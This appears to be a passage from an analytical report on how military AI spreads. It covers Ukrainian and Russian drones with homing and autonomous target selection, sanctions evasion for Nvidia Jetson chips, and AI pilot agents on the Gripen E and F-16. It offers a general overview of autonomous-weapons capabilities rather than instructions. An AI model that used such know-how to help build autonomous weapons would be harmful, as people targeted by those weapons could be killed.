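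Procurement figures support that judgement. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and by April 2026 had delivered more than 92 percent of that number again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The 2025 total is eleven times Auterion's 33,000 modules, so other suppliers would have had to deliver some 340,000 modules that year to match it. In the National Guard, the fibre-optic share of drones in use rose from about a fifth to 70 percent. Russian forces also adopted fibre-optic drones widely. In May 2026 a Ukrainian drone operator put the share at 90 percent of Russian attack drones in the Kharkiv combat area, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026).

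This growth came despite shortages. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), an officer of a National Guard brigade says direct state supply met at most about a third of his unit's demand. The unit got the rest through state-backed purchasing schemes, its own budget and soldiers' own money. Soldiers who pay for a weapon themselves presumably think it works.

The most likely explanation is that the cable solves more of the problem. It protects the link from launch to impact, whereas a terminal guidance module helps mainly after the pilot has found a target, which requires working video. Pilots can lock on from outside the range of portable jammers with a radius of 300 metres. But Russia also has powerful jammers that cover much larger areas, where a radio-controlled drone may lose its video before the pilot finds a target. Cable also lets the pilot aim for a tank's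 weak point or turn away at any time before impact, and the crew doesn't have to trust new software.

Both remedies are upgrades, because both give a new capability to the same basic drone and the same pilots. Comparing them therefore can't show whether upgrades spread faster than new weapons. The comparison does count against Horowitz's observation that capabilities based in hardware often spread more slowly than those based in software. Software loses most of its advantage here because, although code costs nothing to copy, every copy needs its own processor and camera on a drone that will probably fly only once.

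The order could still change, because fibre-optic FPV drones use up a reel of cable on every flight, and sharp rises in component prices have already put contracts and deliveries at risk. Most Ukrainian units fly these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, although the longest cables now reach about 50. Azhnyuk has said terminal guidance lets drones reach targets 50 to 90 kilometres away and beyond, where cable is impractical and a radio link close to the ground is hard to keep.

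## Machine vision in Russian drones built under sanctions

Russian drones face jamming too, and their developers must also obtain electronics despite Western sanctions. By 2026 they had made simple target homing standard on the Molniya, a cheap attack drone that Russian forces launch in the thousands. They had also begun testing Molniyas that appear to pick their own target once a person has chosen the place to attack. The ability to pick targets seems to have come from the V2U, a new drone built around a small commercial computer. Russia therefore seems to have developed this capability on new hardware and spread it through an upgrade, which makes it hard to say that either route was faster.

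Much of the public evidence comes from Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026), which is based on Russian official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel.

| Drone | AI capability | Upgrade or new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet, an established loitering munition | Better sensors, retrained target recognition, automatic steering in the final approach | Upgrade |
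| Molniya, a foam and plywood drone first reported in combat in May 2024 | Simple homing on a target that the operator has marked | Borderline, because the homing came early in the design's life |
| V2U, first reported in 2025 | Navigation, and apparently target selection, without a radio link | New hardware |
| Molniya version under test since May 2026 | The same arrangement of camera and computer as the V2U, with no control antenna | Upgrade |

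### The Lancet and its maker's civilian software

ZALA Aero, a company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group, makes the Lancet attack drone as well as civilian drones that inspect energy infrastructure and look for fires and floods. The civilian drones run software called IRRA, which analyses video on board, marks anything unusual and sends its location to the ground. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he can switch on a feature called "Ira" in the last part of an attack, and it steers the drone onto the target. CSIS infers from the similar names that the military and civilian drones use the same software.

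That inference is plausible, but it rests on one interview and a name. ZALA would also have needed more than shared code. A network trained to spot an overheating pipe can't recognise a howitzer, and CSIS thinks the company must also have collected many images of Ukrainian and Western equipment. If the inference is right, the Lancet fits the first of Horowitz's two futures, in which military algorithms stay close to civilian ones and spread quickly.

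The upgrade reached the battlefield quickly but didn't work reliably at first, so time to first use would overstate its success. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russian forces began using machine vision on the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023, and the Lancet's automatic lock was reportedly malfunctioning by that winter. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

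ZALA has since reported better imaging, retrained networks and hits on fast-moving targets, including a Ukrainian Magura V7 naval drone. Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS they doubted that the Lancet had steered itself in that attack, because its path in the video looked like the work of a human operator. The flight path is only indirect evidence, so it doesn't rule out autonomous steering.

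*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), which uses the Lancet as its main example of Russia's approach, makes the much stronger claim that autonomous software selects targets without meaningful human review. The article cites about 2,800 documented strikes through mid-2024 and a Russian claim of a 77.7 percent hit rate. These numbers measure effectiveness, and a good operator watching a video feed could achieve them without any autonomy. Ruzic's own examples point towards human control. In January 2026 a Lancet destroyed a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun after reconnaissance drones had sent the gun's coordinates. The upgrades the article lists include longer-range antennas and better video transmission, which are mainly useful if somebody is watching the video.

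CSIS likewise describes a usual sequence in which a reconnaissance drone finds a possible target, the ground station selects it, and the Lancet receives the coordinates and some images. On this evidence, the AI helps the operator finish an attack, much as the Ukrainian modules do.

### Homing as standard on the Molniya

Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya in garages, working closely with soldiers at the front. The Russian state then financed mass production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it. The first model flew 30 to 40 kilometres with a payload of a few kilograms, and the twin-engined Molniya-2 can fly up to 80.

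The Molniya's homing system does the same job as the Ukrainian modules in a simpler way. Once the operator has locked on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background. It does not identify the object, so it can't tell a tank from a tractor. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, calls it "a video tracker marketed as artificial intelligence". CSIS describes the mechanism similarly but calls it AI, so the disagreement is mostly about the label. The distinction still matters when comparing the two armies, because Ukraine's TFL-1 module does recognise the object it follows.

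According to CSIS, every version of the Molniya now in mass production has such functions by default. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. The Molniya initially cost about $300, and a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. CSIS puts the price of a Lancet at around $50,000. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniya-2s launched that month would have cost about $11 million in total, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets. At Ruzic's lower price of $30,000 to $35,000 each, the Lancets would still have cost about $12 million to $14 million.

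The launch numbers show that Russia could put a tracker on a cheap drone at scale. They don't measure how much the tracker contributed, because they don't count hits, and nobody has published how often the homing engaged or succeeded.

The airframe is probably one reason homing became standard here when it had spread slowly on Ukraine's FPV drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally works on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances, but that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target. The other reason is the lack of a good alternative, since a reel of optical cable long enough for 80 kilometres would be very heavy for a small drone. This supports Azhnyuk's argument about long-range flights.

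### Independent target selection on the V2U

The V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. Its onboard computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin mounted on a Chinese circuit board. Companies and students use the same module to run AI on robots. The drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, an open-source program that finds objects in images. Russian developers have similarly saved effort on language models by adapting foreign ones.

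The V2U was a new weapon, but it reached the front in substantial numbers. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described an unnamed Russian drone that closely matches it. The institute reported that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. That would be 900 to 1,500 a month, well above the 400 Lancets of September. The institute still concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. If the launch rate is roughly right, a new design made of commercial parts can spread about as fast as an upgrade, which counts against the first of the four predictions.

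The evidence that the V2U selects its own targets is stronger for later examples than for early ones. Drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could at least sometimes communicate with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could choose a target for them or call them off after launch.

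In the best-known V2U incident, in May 2025, seven of the drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together, according to CSIS. CSIS may be right to take this as evidence of autonomous target selection and group decision-making, but the incident happened before the known examples without modems, so an operator could have redirected the drones. An outside observer would also need the mission file to be sure that they had left their route.

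Claims about swarming are weaker still. The V2U's wings carry distinctive markings. CSIS suggests that the drones use these to recognise one another and keep formation without radio, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

It is also unclear what the software recognises. CSIS says the V2U relies on contrast, shape and motion rather than classifying objects. That sounds more like the Molniya's simple tracker, since developers normally train YOLOv5 to sort objects into named classes, such as cars and people. The difference matters because a drone has to classify objects, even if it does so unreliably, to choose a military truck over a bus.

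### The move from the V2U to the Molniya

On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya had attacked a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board, and no control antenna. In InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026), he says that investigators had earlier found the same arrangement in the V2U, which Russia had been using to train its neural network.

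Ukrainian officials date the first tests of autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026, about a year after the first reports of the V2U and six or seven months after Ukrainian forces recovered examples without a modem. Nobody outside Russia knows how long the V2U took to develop, so its development time can't be compared with the time taken to upgrade the Molniya. The dates do suggest that the upgrade was quick because Russia had already done much of the experimental work on the V2U.

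Other parts of the technology have moved between weapons. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, describes a navigation module called Susanin, which compares the view from an ordinary camera with stored images of the ground. Russia uses it, or systems based on it, in the Molniya and in two much larger drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Gilli and Gilli would expect each new platform to create a new integration problem. Reuse across such different aircraft suggests the problem was manageable here, although it doesn't show that the module works equally well in all of them.

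According to AIN, the final step to autonomy could let Russia's long-range drones hunt for moving vehicles in areas where their crews have no connection to them. Without that autonomy, a drone that lacks a satellite link or a chain of relay stations can attack only places whose coordinates its crew already knows.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flying towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no human had piloted it. The Ukrainian commanders and experts he interviewed said Russian operators had programmed the drone to go to that station, where its software was supposed to choose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

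So the software chose the object at a site that people had selected. This is narrower autonomy than searching a city for anything that looks like an enemy. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". It still goes a step beyond terminal guidance, because no pilot marks the object.

The code is much stronger evidence of target selection than the missing antenna or the Jetson Orin computer that investigators found. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that Russia had not encrypted the module, so they could read which types of object, such as propane tanks, the software had been trained to recognise and attack. The missing antenna doesn't prove target selection because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without one. The Jetson could be there only to help the drone navigate, but AIN points out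 that a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi is enough for visual navigation, so the choice of a costlier Jetson suggests target selection without proving it.

Only Ukrainian investigators have described that code, and Ukraine has an interest in publicising the threat. Times reporters saw the remains of two other AI-guided Molniyas and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia confirmed were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. That drone hit a wall on its way to the station, so its software may never have selected a target. The immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been a navigation error, and nobody could stop the drone.

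Russian officials have confirmed the general direction of the work. At a training exercise in August 2026, Deputy Defence Minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov said the armed forces were paying special attention to modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). He didn't mention Zaporizhzhia, and officials have reasons to exaggerate.

Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Autonomous drones may have killed earlier in the war. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight in about mid-2024. If so, both armies developed the capability under the same pressure, and neither needed to copy the other.

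The scale of Russian use is unclear. Three days before the strike, Beskrestnov said that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026). Kramer calls the system experimental. KQ2's *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* (2026) reports that the city's acting mayor counted 54 strikes aimed at petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, with four people killed and 29 injured. That count doesn't separate autonomous drones from piloted ones. If Beskrestnov is right, the upgrade went from first tests to wide use in about two months, but more than two strikes a day on one kind of target could also be a large trial.

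### Where the chips come from

CSIS traced the hardware using Ukrainian military intelligence's public database of foreign parts recovered from Russian weapons. In January 2026 the database held more than 5,350 components. Bondar's team kept only the kinds of drone component that onboard AI needs, which left 705: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors.

American companies made about 69 percent of the memory units, just under 57 percent of the processors and about 38 percent of the sensors, or about 56 percent of the three categories combined. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total but about 16 percent of the sensors. Swiss companies made more than a fifth of the processors.

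These percentages are based on a study that includes every processor that could in theory support AI, and its sensors include the accelerometers and gyroscopes that keep a drone stable. Many of the 705 parts may never have run an AI program or supplied data to one, so the percentages aren't shares of Russia's AI hardware. CSIS says that open sources can't establish the parts' precise effect on autonomy. The clearest examples of AI hardware are a handful of Nvidia computers, including Jetson Orins from a V2U and a Shahed-136, and an older Jetson TX2 from a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

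The sample consists of what Ukraine recovered and catalogued. A drone that explodes leaves less to examine than one that crashes intact, and an unusual weapon may get more attention than a common one like the Molniya. We therefore can't infer from the shares what a typical Russian drone contains.

The low Chinese figure is also a poor measure of China's role in supply, because CSIS assigned each part to the country where its manufacturer has its headquarters, regardless of where the part was made or who sold it to Russia. In the same study, CSIS describes China as the main channel through which restricted chips reach Russia. StateWatch reports that Ukrainian experts found mostly Chinese components in captured Molniyas, including cameras and flight controllers. That finding is compatible with the low CSIS figure, because a Chinese flight controller may contain an American or Swiss chip, and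 the 705 parts CSIS counted don't include drone motors.

Russia also relies on extensive procurement networks for foreign goods, particularly American ones, to build the Lancet, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*.

Sanctions have not allowed the United States to cut off the American chips that Russian drones rely on. Nvidia told the Times that it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia but that resellers make it widely available. The module costs a few hundred dollars. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports four families of Russian weapons with the module, including a cruise missile whose Jetson dates from early 2025, three years into the full-scale war.

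Tighter enforcement would affect some capabilities more than others. According to AIN, visual navigation and homing on a marked target can run on a credit-card-sized computer like the Raspberry Pi, for which Chinese companies make substitutes. A Jetson is more useful for detecting and classifying targets. Cutting off the supply of these computers might therefore slow the spread of autonomous Molniyas but barely affect basic homing. It would not stop Russian developers from using the open-source software they already have.

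### Did Russia need new organisations?

Russia built new organisations for drone warfare, which at first sight contradicts the expectation that upgrades need little organisational change.

The entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel outside the army in 2022, as a small group of engineers with a training course for drone operators. It grew into a network with centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. The centres have trained thousands of people, usually in courses of two to three months, while some contract soldiers get only three weeks of training in total before they go to the front. Archangel's engineers also developed their own equipment, and in August 2025 the group began helping Kalashnikov choose independent drone designs for mass production.

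The Ministry of Defence then copied the volunteers. In August 2024 it set up the Rubicon centre, an elite drone unit that is also a training school. It absorbed experienced volunteer formations into the centre. Rubicon's instructors also fight, and they travel between sectors of the front to teach new tactics. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt improvements in Russian coordination and more attacks on the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drones depend on. In 2025 Russia formally established a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, with Rubicon as its leading formation. The branch may have its own academy by 2027.

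Almost none of this was for machine vision. Archangel began a year before the Lancet's first reported use of machine vision, and Rubicon's achievements came largely from better tactics and trained crews. The changes specific to AI look much smaller. At the Voin Centre, a state organisation that gives young people military training, instructors learn to use a machine vision guidance tool called Ploshchad alongside other equipment. This adds to an existing course, which is about as much change as Horowitz would expect from an upgrade.

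Russia needed the new organisations to create the installed base. According to Military Times' *Behind attacks on Ukrainian cities Russia is building a drone empire* (2025), Russia made 2.5 times as many drones in 2024 as in 2023, and it had to train people to fly them. As with the Ukrainian modules, the Molniya's tracker would be of little use without these complementary assets. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* similarly attributes advantage to the organisational and industrial capacity to keep improving a weapon after it enters combat.

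Volunteers made the early changes, opening schools and designing the Molniya while many commanders resisted, which fits Horowitz's view of young organisations. The Institute for the Study of War warned in June 2025 that the Kremlin's growing control over volunteer groups might slow AI development. The Molniya's progress since then suggests that state money and mass production did not stop AI development, though it might have been faster with less interference.

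### Kronshtadt's unfulfilled plans

Kronshtadt is a private company that relied heavily on state contracts and worked closely with state research institutes. In 2021 it presented a new operator's workstation for the Orion, its large reconnaissance and strike drone. AI would combine data from several sensors, show known but hidden objects in the operator's view of the terrain, and do part of the operator's work. Kronshtadt also promoted a combat aircraft called the Grom, which would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones.

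Little of this has appeared in combat. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot down Orions, and specialists who examined the wreckage found no advanced onboard computer like those AI usually requires. In 2023 Kronshtadt brought in another manufacturer to develop swarm software, which CSIS takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own work had failed. At a Russian arms exhibition in 2024, the company showed only an updated airframe for the Grom. By August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy, with mounting debts and lawsuits from subcontractors.

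CSIS attributes Kronshtadt's difficulties to overpromising, dependence on government contracts and a lack of production capacity. It also mentions sanctions, but ZALA and the makers of the Molniya and V2U faced those too. Kronshtadt had relevant software. It worked with a state institute to develop Mushtra-E, which lets a unit retrain its drones' image recognition on its own footage. Retraining addresses a problem that Ukraine's Avengers team encountered when its early training footage went out of date.

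The failure complicates the case for upgrades. Kronshtadt's workstation was an upgrade to an existing aircraft, and there is no public confirmation that it is in operational use, but the V2U, a new weapon, reached the front. In Russia, low cost and frequent contact with users seem to have mattered more than whether the AI went into an old design or a new one. That conclusion is tentative because the Orion is a large, long-range aircraft, while the others are small and expendable. Molniya builders can correct a mistake in the next batch, whereas Kronshtadt had far fewer chances to get a far more complicated machine right.

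## AI pilots in the Gripen E and the F-16

Sweden has handed control of a Gripen E to an AI agent, a program that reads the aircraft's sensor data and decides how to fly, and the United States has done the same with an F-16. Both jets had a pilot aboard. The Swedish work took less than six months, according to its makers, while the American work took more than two years. The design of the two aircraft's electronics probably explains much of the difference. Neither agent was in service by late 2026, so Sweden's faster development had not yet led to faster adoption.

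### How an agent learns air combat

The Swedish trials used Centaur, an agent that the German defence company Helsing has been developing since 2023. Saab installed it on its Gripen E, the newest single-seat version of the fighter. Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, funded the work as Project Beyond. Centaur handles combat beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can see only on their sensors. According to *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI* (Felstead, 2025), Centaur takes in the mission plan, the rules of engagement, sensor data and orders from commanders. It outputs manoeuvres, decisions about engaging targets, and messages to other aircraft.

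Helsing uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error in a simulator how to turn those inputs into those outputs, instead of following rules written by a programmer. At each step the network receives a description of the fight and picks an action. It might earn a point for shooting down the opponent and lose one if its own aircraft is destroyed. Training adjusts the network to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. Helsing uses a variant called self-play, in which the opponent is another copy of the agent and so gets harder to beat as the agent improves.

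Rewards come late in this kind of combat. A missile can take a minute to arrive, so the turn that made the shot possible earns nothing at first. The usual solution is to train the agent to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. With one step per second and γ at 0.99, a hit after 60 seconds is worth 55 percent of an immediate one. With γ at 0.9 it is worth about 0.2 percent, and the agent would have almost no reason to plan for the missile's whole flight. These values are only illustrative, since Saab and Helsing's announcements don't include the rewards or discounts they used.

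Helsing's head of AI, Antoine Bordes, said the agent had gathered around 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours. GovConExec, citing Helsing's website, reports that the agent took more than 500,000 simulated flight hours to reach human-level performance. The two figures roughly agree if a pilot-year means flying day and night, because 50 such years contain 438,000 hours. A human who flew 200 hours a year would need 2,500 years to reach 500,000. The agent learns far less from each hour than a person does, but it can accumulate simulated hours much faster.

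The agent also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulated missile turns more tightly than the real one, the agent will learn tactics that fail in combat. Flight tests can reveal errors in how the simulator models the aircraft and its sensors, but not errors in the missile model if the missiles are still simulated, as they were in the Swedish trials.

### Connecting the agent to the aircraft

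In both fighters, software turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. This software is flight-critical, meaning an error can crash the aircraft, so engineers have to test every change at length. Mission software handles sensors, weapons and tactics, and the aircraft can keep flying if that software fails.

The Gripen E separates its mission software from the code that keeps the jet in the air, so Saab could add Centaur to the former without rewriting the latter. Centaur sends a command to turn or climb, and the existing flight control system carries it out. Johan Segertoft, who heads Saab's Gripen business, stressed that Centaur runs in the jet's main electronics, with access to all its sensors, rather than on "a stand-alone computer hidden away in the aircraft". Saab says this design also allowed the jet to fly with Centaur outside military test ranges.

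The Americans took a different approach with the F-16, a 1970s design. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, jointly run a programme called VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model). Engineers fit each jet with a kit that connects an AI agent to the flight controls and sensors. DARPA (2026) says the kit leaves the aircraft's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control.

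An agent can move an F-16's control surfaces through the existing flight computer, but it can't push the throttle lever, so the kit includes an automatic throttle. The kit also needs hardware that keeps the agent within the aircraft's limits, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026).

The Swedish upgrade is software alone, so a second Gripen E would need only a copy of the program and permission to fly with it. Each additional F-16 needs a kit and time in a hangar, because the American upgrade is a module fitted to the aircraft.

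Saab credits the speed of the work to the architecture it had already designed for the Gripen E, whose first production-standard aircraft flew in 2019. Older Gripens, including the Gripen D that Centaur flew against, would presumably take longer to upgrade. An air force that wants upgrades this fast may first have to buy new aircraft, which makes it harder to treat upgrades and new hardware as alternative ways to get the same capability.

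### What the tests measured

Centaur flew on three test flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Once the pilot had switched it on, it manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, it flew against a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and sometimes cut off data from command and control to test how Centaur performed without it, according to Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025). TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that an airborne early-warning aircraft helped both sides.

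Saab and Helsing both say that Centaur controlled the Gripen E in flight, but Shephard's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says that the first two tests used a simulator and that in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. The confusion may have arisen because only the third flight had a real opponent. If Shephard is right, the achievement was much smaller, since an agent that advises a pilot doesn't need a connection to the flight controls.

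Neither Helsing nor Saab has published how many engagements Centaur won. Helsing (2025) claims "human-level capabilities", and Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, said it was no longer "a given" that a human would win. The tests are good evidence that Centaur could fly the jet using real sensor data, but without a score they are weak evidence about how well it fights.

In June 2026, pilots flew the U.S. Air Force's modified F-16s to check that they worked safely, and in July an AI agent took control for the first time, according to the service's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took it back to land.

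DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme will next use these jets to test several agents. Aerospace America describes a sequence modelled on pilot training. The agents start with dogfights, move on to single opponents at growing distances, then fly in pairs, and finally fly four against four. New human pilots need perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four-against-four combat. At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare.

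DARPA had achieved an AI dogfight much earlier, in September 2023, when an agent flew the X-62A, a unique and heavily modified F-16, against a crewed F-16. But Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the AIR programme, said that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. On the VENOM aircraft they must use the same sensors as human pilots. Sweden seems to have been ahead in using live sensors, because Centaur had tracked a real aircraft with the Gripen's own sensors in 2025. In September 2026 Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step for the American work.

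Each jet had a pilot on board who could take back control at any time. The Air Force calls this "human on the loop", meaning a person supervises the agent and can intervene but doesn't approve each manoeuvre. In the Gripen, the pilot also kept the decision to fire. These pilots had much more control than a Ukrainian or Russian crew has over a homing drone after jamming has cut the link. That control depends on having somebody in the cockpit, but both countries' developers also intend their agents for uncrewed aircraft.

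### How much faster was the Gripen?

The makers' figure of less than six months covers the time from defining the test scenario to the first flight. Comparisons that use other starting points give very different results.

| Start of the clock | Gripen E | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Development of the agent or kit | About two years, from 2023 | Just over three years, with agents in training at the same time |
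| Main work on the aircraft | Eight weeks, from April 2025 | 27 months, from April 2024 |

The American programme took about one and a half times as long by the first measure and nearly fifteen times as long by the second. The first measure understates the American effort because it leaves out the earlier agents that flew the X-62A. The second makes the Swedish programme look faster than it was, because Saab and Helsing began training and testing Centaur on Gripen simulation data months before April. Saab may also have had a head start. The trade publication Aviation International News (AIN), in *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), reports that Saab had been testing its own agents on the Gripen E for around two years by November 2026, which would put some of those tests before Centaur's first flight. Felstead (2026), in *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its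 own AI agents*, dates the first test to 2025, which could be before or after that flight.

The two programmes also had different aims. Sweden wanted to try one agent in one kind of fight, as part of its studies for a future fighter. The Americans were building a test fleet of six aircraft that could carry many agents, including ones that had never flown, so the kit had to protect the jet from all of them. That took months of ground tests and a team of hundreds. DARPA has invested more than $132 million in AIR. Much of this is a one-off cost, and the second and third agents should take far less time to install than the first. Their installation times would make a fairer comparison with Centaur's.

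Almost all the Swedish claims come from companies that are selling the technology. Saab also owns 5 percent of Helsing, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. Segertoft said that the jet was "not a test aircraft" and that Saab could deliver the same thing to a customer. Jennings, in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI*, calls it a testbed, and AIN calls it an early development aircraft. Perhaps all three descriptions are right, and it was a development airframe running the standard software. Even so, a flight by the manufacturer's own jet doesn't show that an air force could load the program across its fleet.

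The avionics still matter, whatever DARPA's aims were. DARPA's engineers had to add a throttle mechanism and build an interface to an old F-16, while Saab's engineers had to do neither for the Gripen E.

### Since the first flights

In November 2026, 17 months after Centaur's first flight, Saab and Helsing were still developing it, and nobody had announced a decision to put it into service. Saab had by then revealed its own agents. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that one of them had also flown the Gripen E in combat scenarios beyond visual range.

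Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists in October 2026 that these agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the only obstacle was the ability of FMV and the air force to absorb them, which could take "months, or single digits of years", so it could mean 2027 or 2035. Shephard's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expects operational testing or use within months, but further testing would not mean the agents were in service.

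If Nilsson is right about the cause, organisational capital is now the main constraint, and this upgrade isn't one of the cheap and undemanding ones. The agent does the work that defines a fighter pilot, and Horowitz expects innovations that threaten an elite's status to spread slowly. Saab seems aware of this problem. Segertoft says the pilot will remain the commander and have more "free brain power" for other things. But Saab, as the manufacturer, has an obvious interest in blaming its customer for a delay, and FMV may reasonably want more evidence than three flights with Centaur and some lightly documented ones with Saab's agents. There is no public sign that Swedish pilots have resisted.

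More computing power won't shorten that wait. Saab now trains agents at Sferical AI, a Swedish computing centre it partly owns, which has 1,152 Nvidia processors. According to AIN, the centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time Saab's older computers took to run it 1,200 times. This lets Saab retrain an agent much faster, but the air force must still decide whether to trust it.

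The American agents may never reach the ordinary F-16 fleet. DARPA says VENOM shows that standard aircraft can be converted, but the agency plans to pass the finished agents to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside fighters. Helsing also supplies AI for the Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that Airbus is developing for the German Air Force (Airbus, 2024). These plans count against the prediction that an upgrade spreads only within its installed base, because an agent that starts on an old fighter can move to a new aircraft. Each move requires retraining for the way the new aircraft turns, accelerates and senses, which Gilli and Gilli would expect to be slow.

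### Could one update reach many air forces?

Both fighters are widely exported, so a single supplier could in principle upgrade several air forces at once.

| Aircraft | Air forces |
|---|---|
| Gripen E and its two-seat version, the F | Sweden and Brazil; Thailand and Colombia ordered it in 2025 |
| Gripen C and D | Sweden, Czechia, Hungary, South Africa, Thailand |
| F-16 | United States, Argentina, Bahrain, Belgium, Bulgaria, Chile, Egypt, Greece, Indonesia, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Morocco, Oman, Pakistan, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Singapore, Slovakia, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates |

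TWZ suggests that a production version of Centaur could attract the Gripen E's export customers. Supplying them would be the easiest technically because they fly the same new design, but the fleet is small, with 117 aircraft ordered (60 by Sweden, 36 by Brazil, 17 by Colombia and 4 by Thailand). Customers use different weapons and data links, so Saab would have to adapt and test the agent for each.

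Air forces fly around 2,000 F-16s, but the aircraft has been in production for half a century and the computers on board vary widely. VENOM's engineers have converted only the F-16C. Even if the United States offered the kit to every air force that flies the F-16, mechanics would have to install it one aircraft at a time, and many air forces would need a different version.

Exporting an AI pilot would also require a licence from Sweden's Inspectorate of Strategic Products, and Centaur would probably need a German licence as well because Helsing is a German company. Saab's own agents would not need the German licence, so by developing them Saab may have removed one government check on exports. The customer's military aviation authority would then have to certify the software as safe to fly, and its commanders would have to decide what the agent may do in combat. Jennings reports that Saab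 wants to produce new software versions in days and weeks. If every version needed new approval from several governments, getting approval would take longer than writing the software.

The United States has more power over F-16 owners, most of whom depend on it for parts and software. It banned arms sales to Venezuela in 2006, which cut the Venezuelan air force off from legal American support for the F-16s it had bought in the 1980s. Venezuela kept flying the aircraft, but they became outdated.

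An exporter could use the same leverage over an AI agent. It would struggle to take back an agent already loaded on a customer's jets, but it could refuse to retrain the agent. An agent trained against today's missiles will become less useful as opponents acquire new ones, unless the customer has its own simulator, data and engineers to retrain it.

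## Language models added to the Maven targeting system

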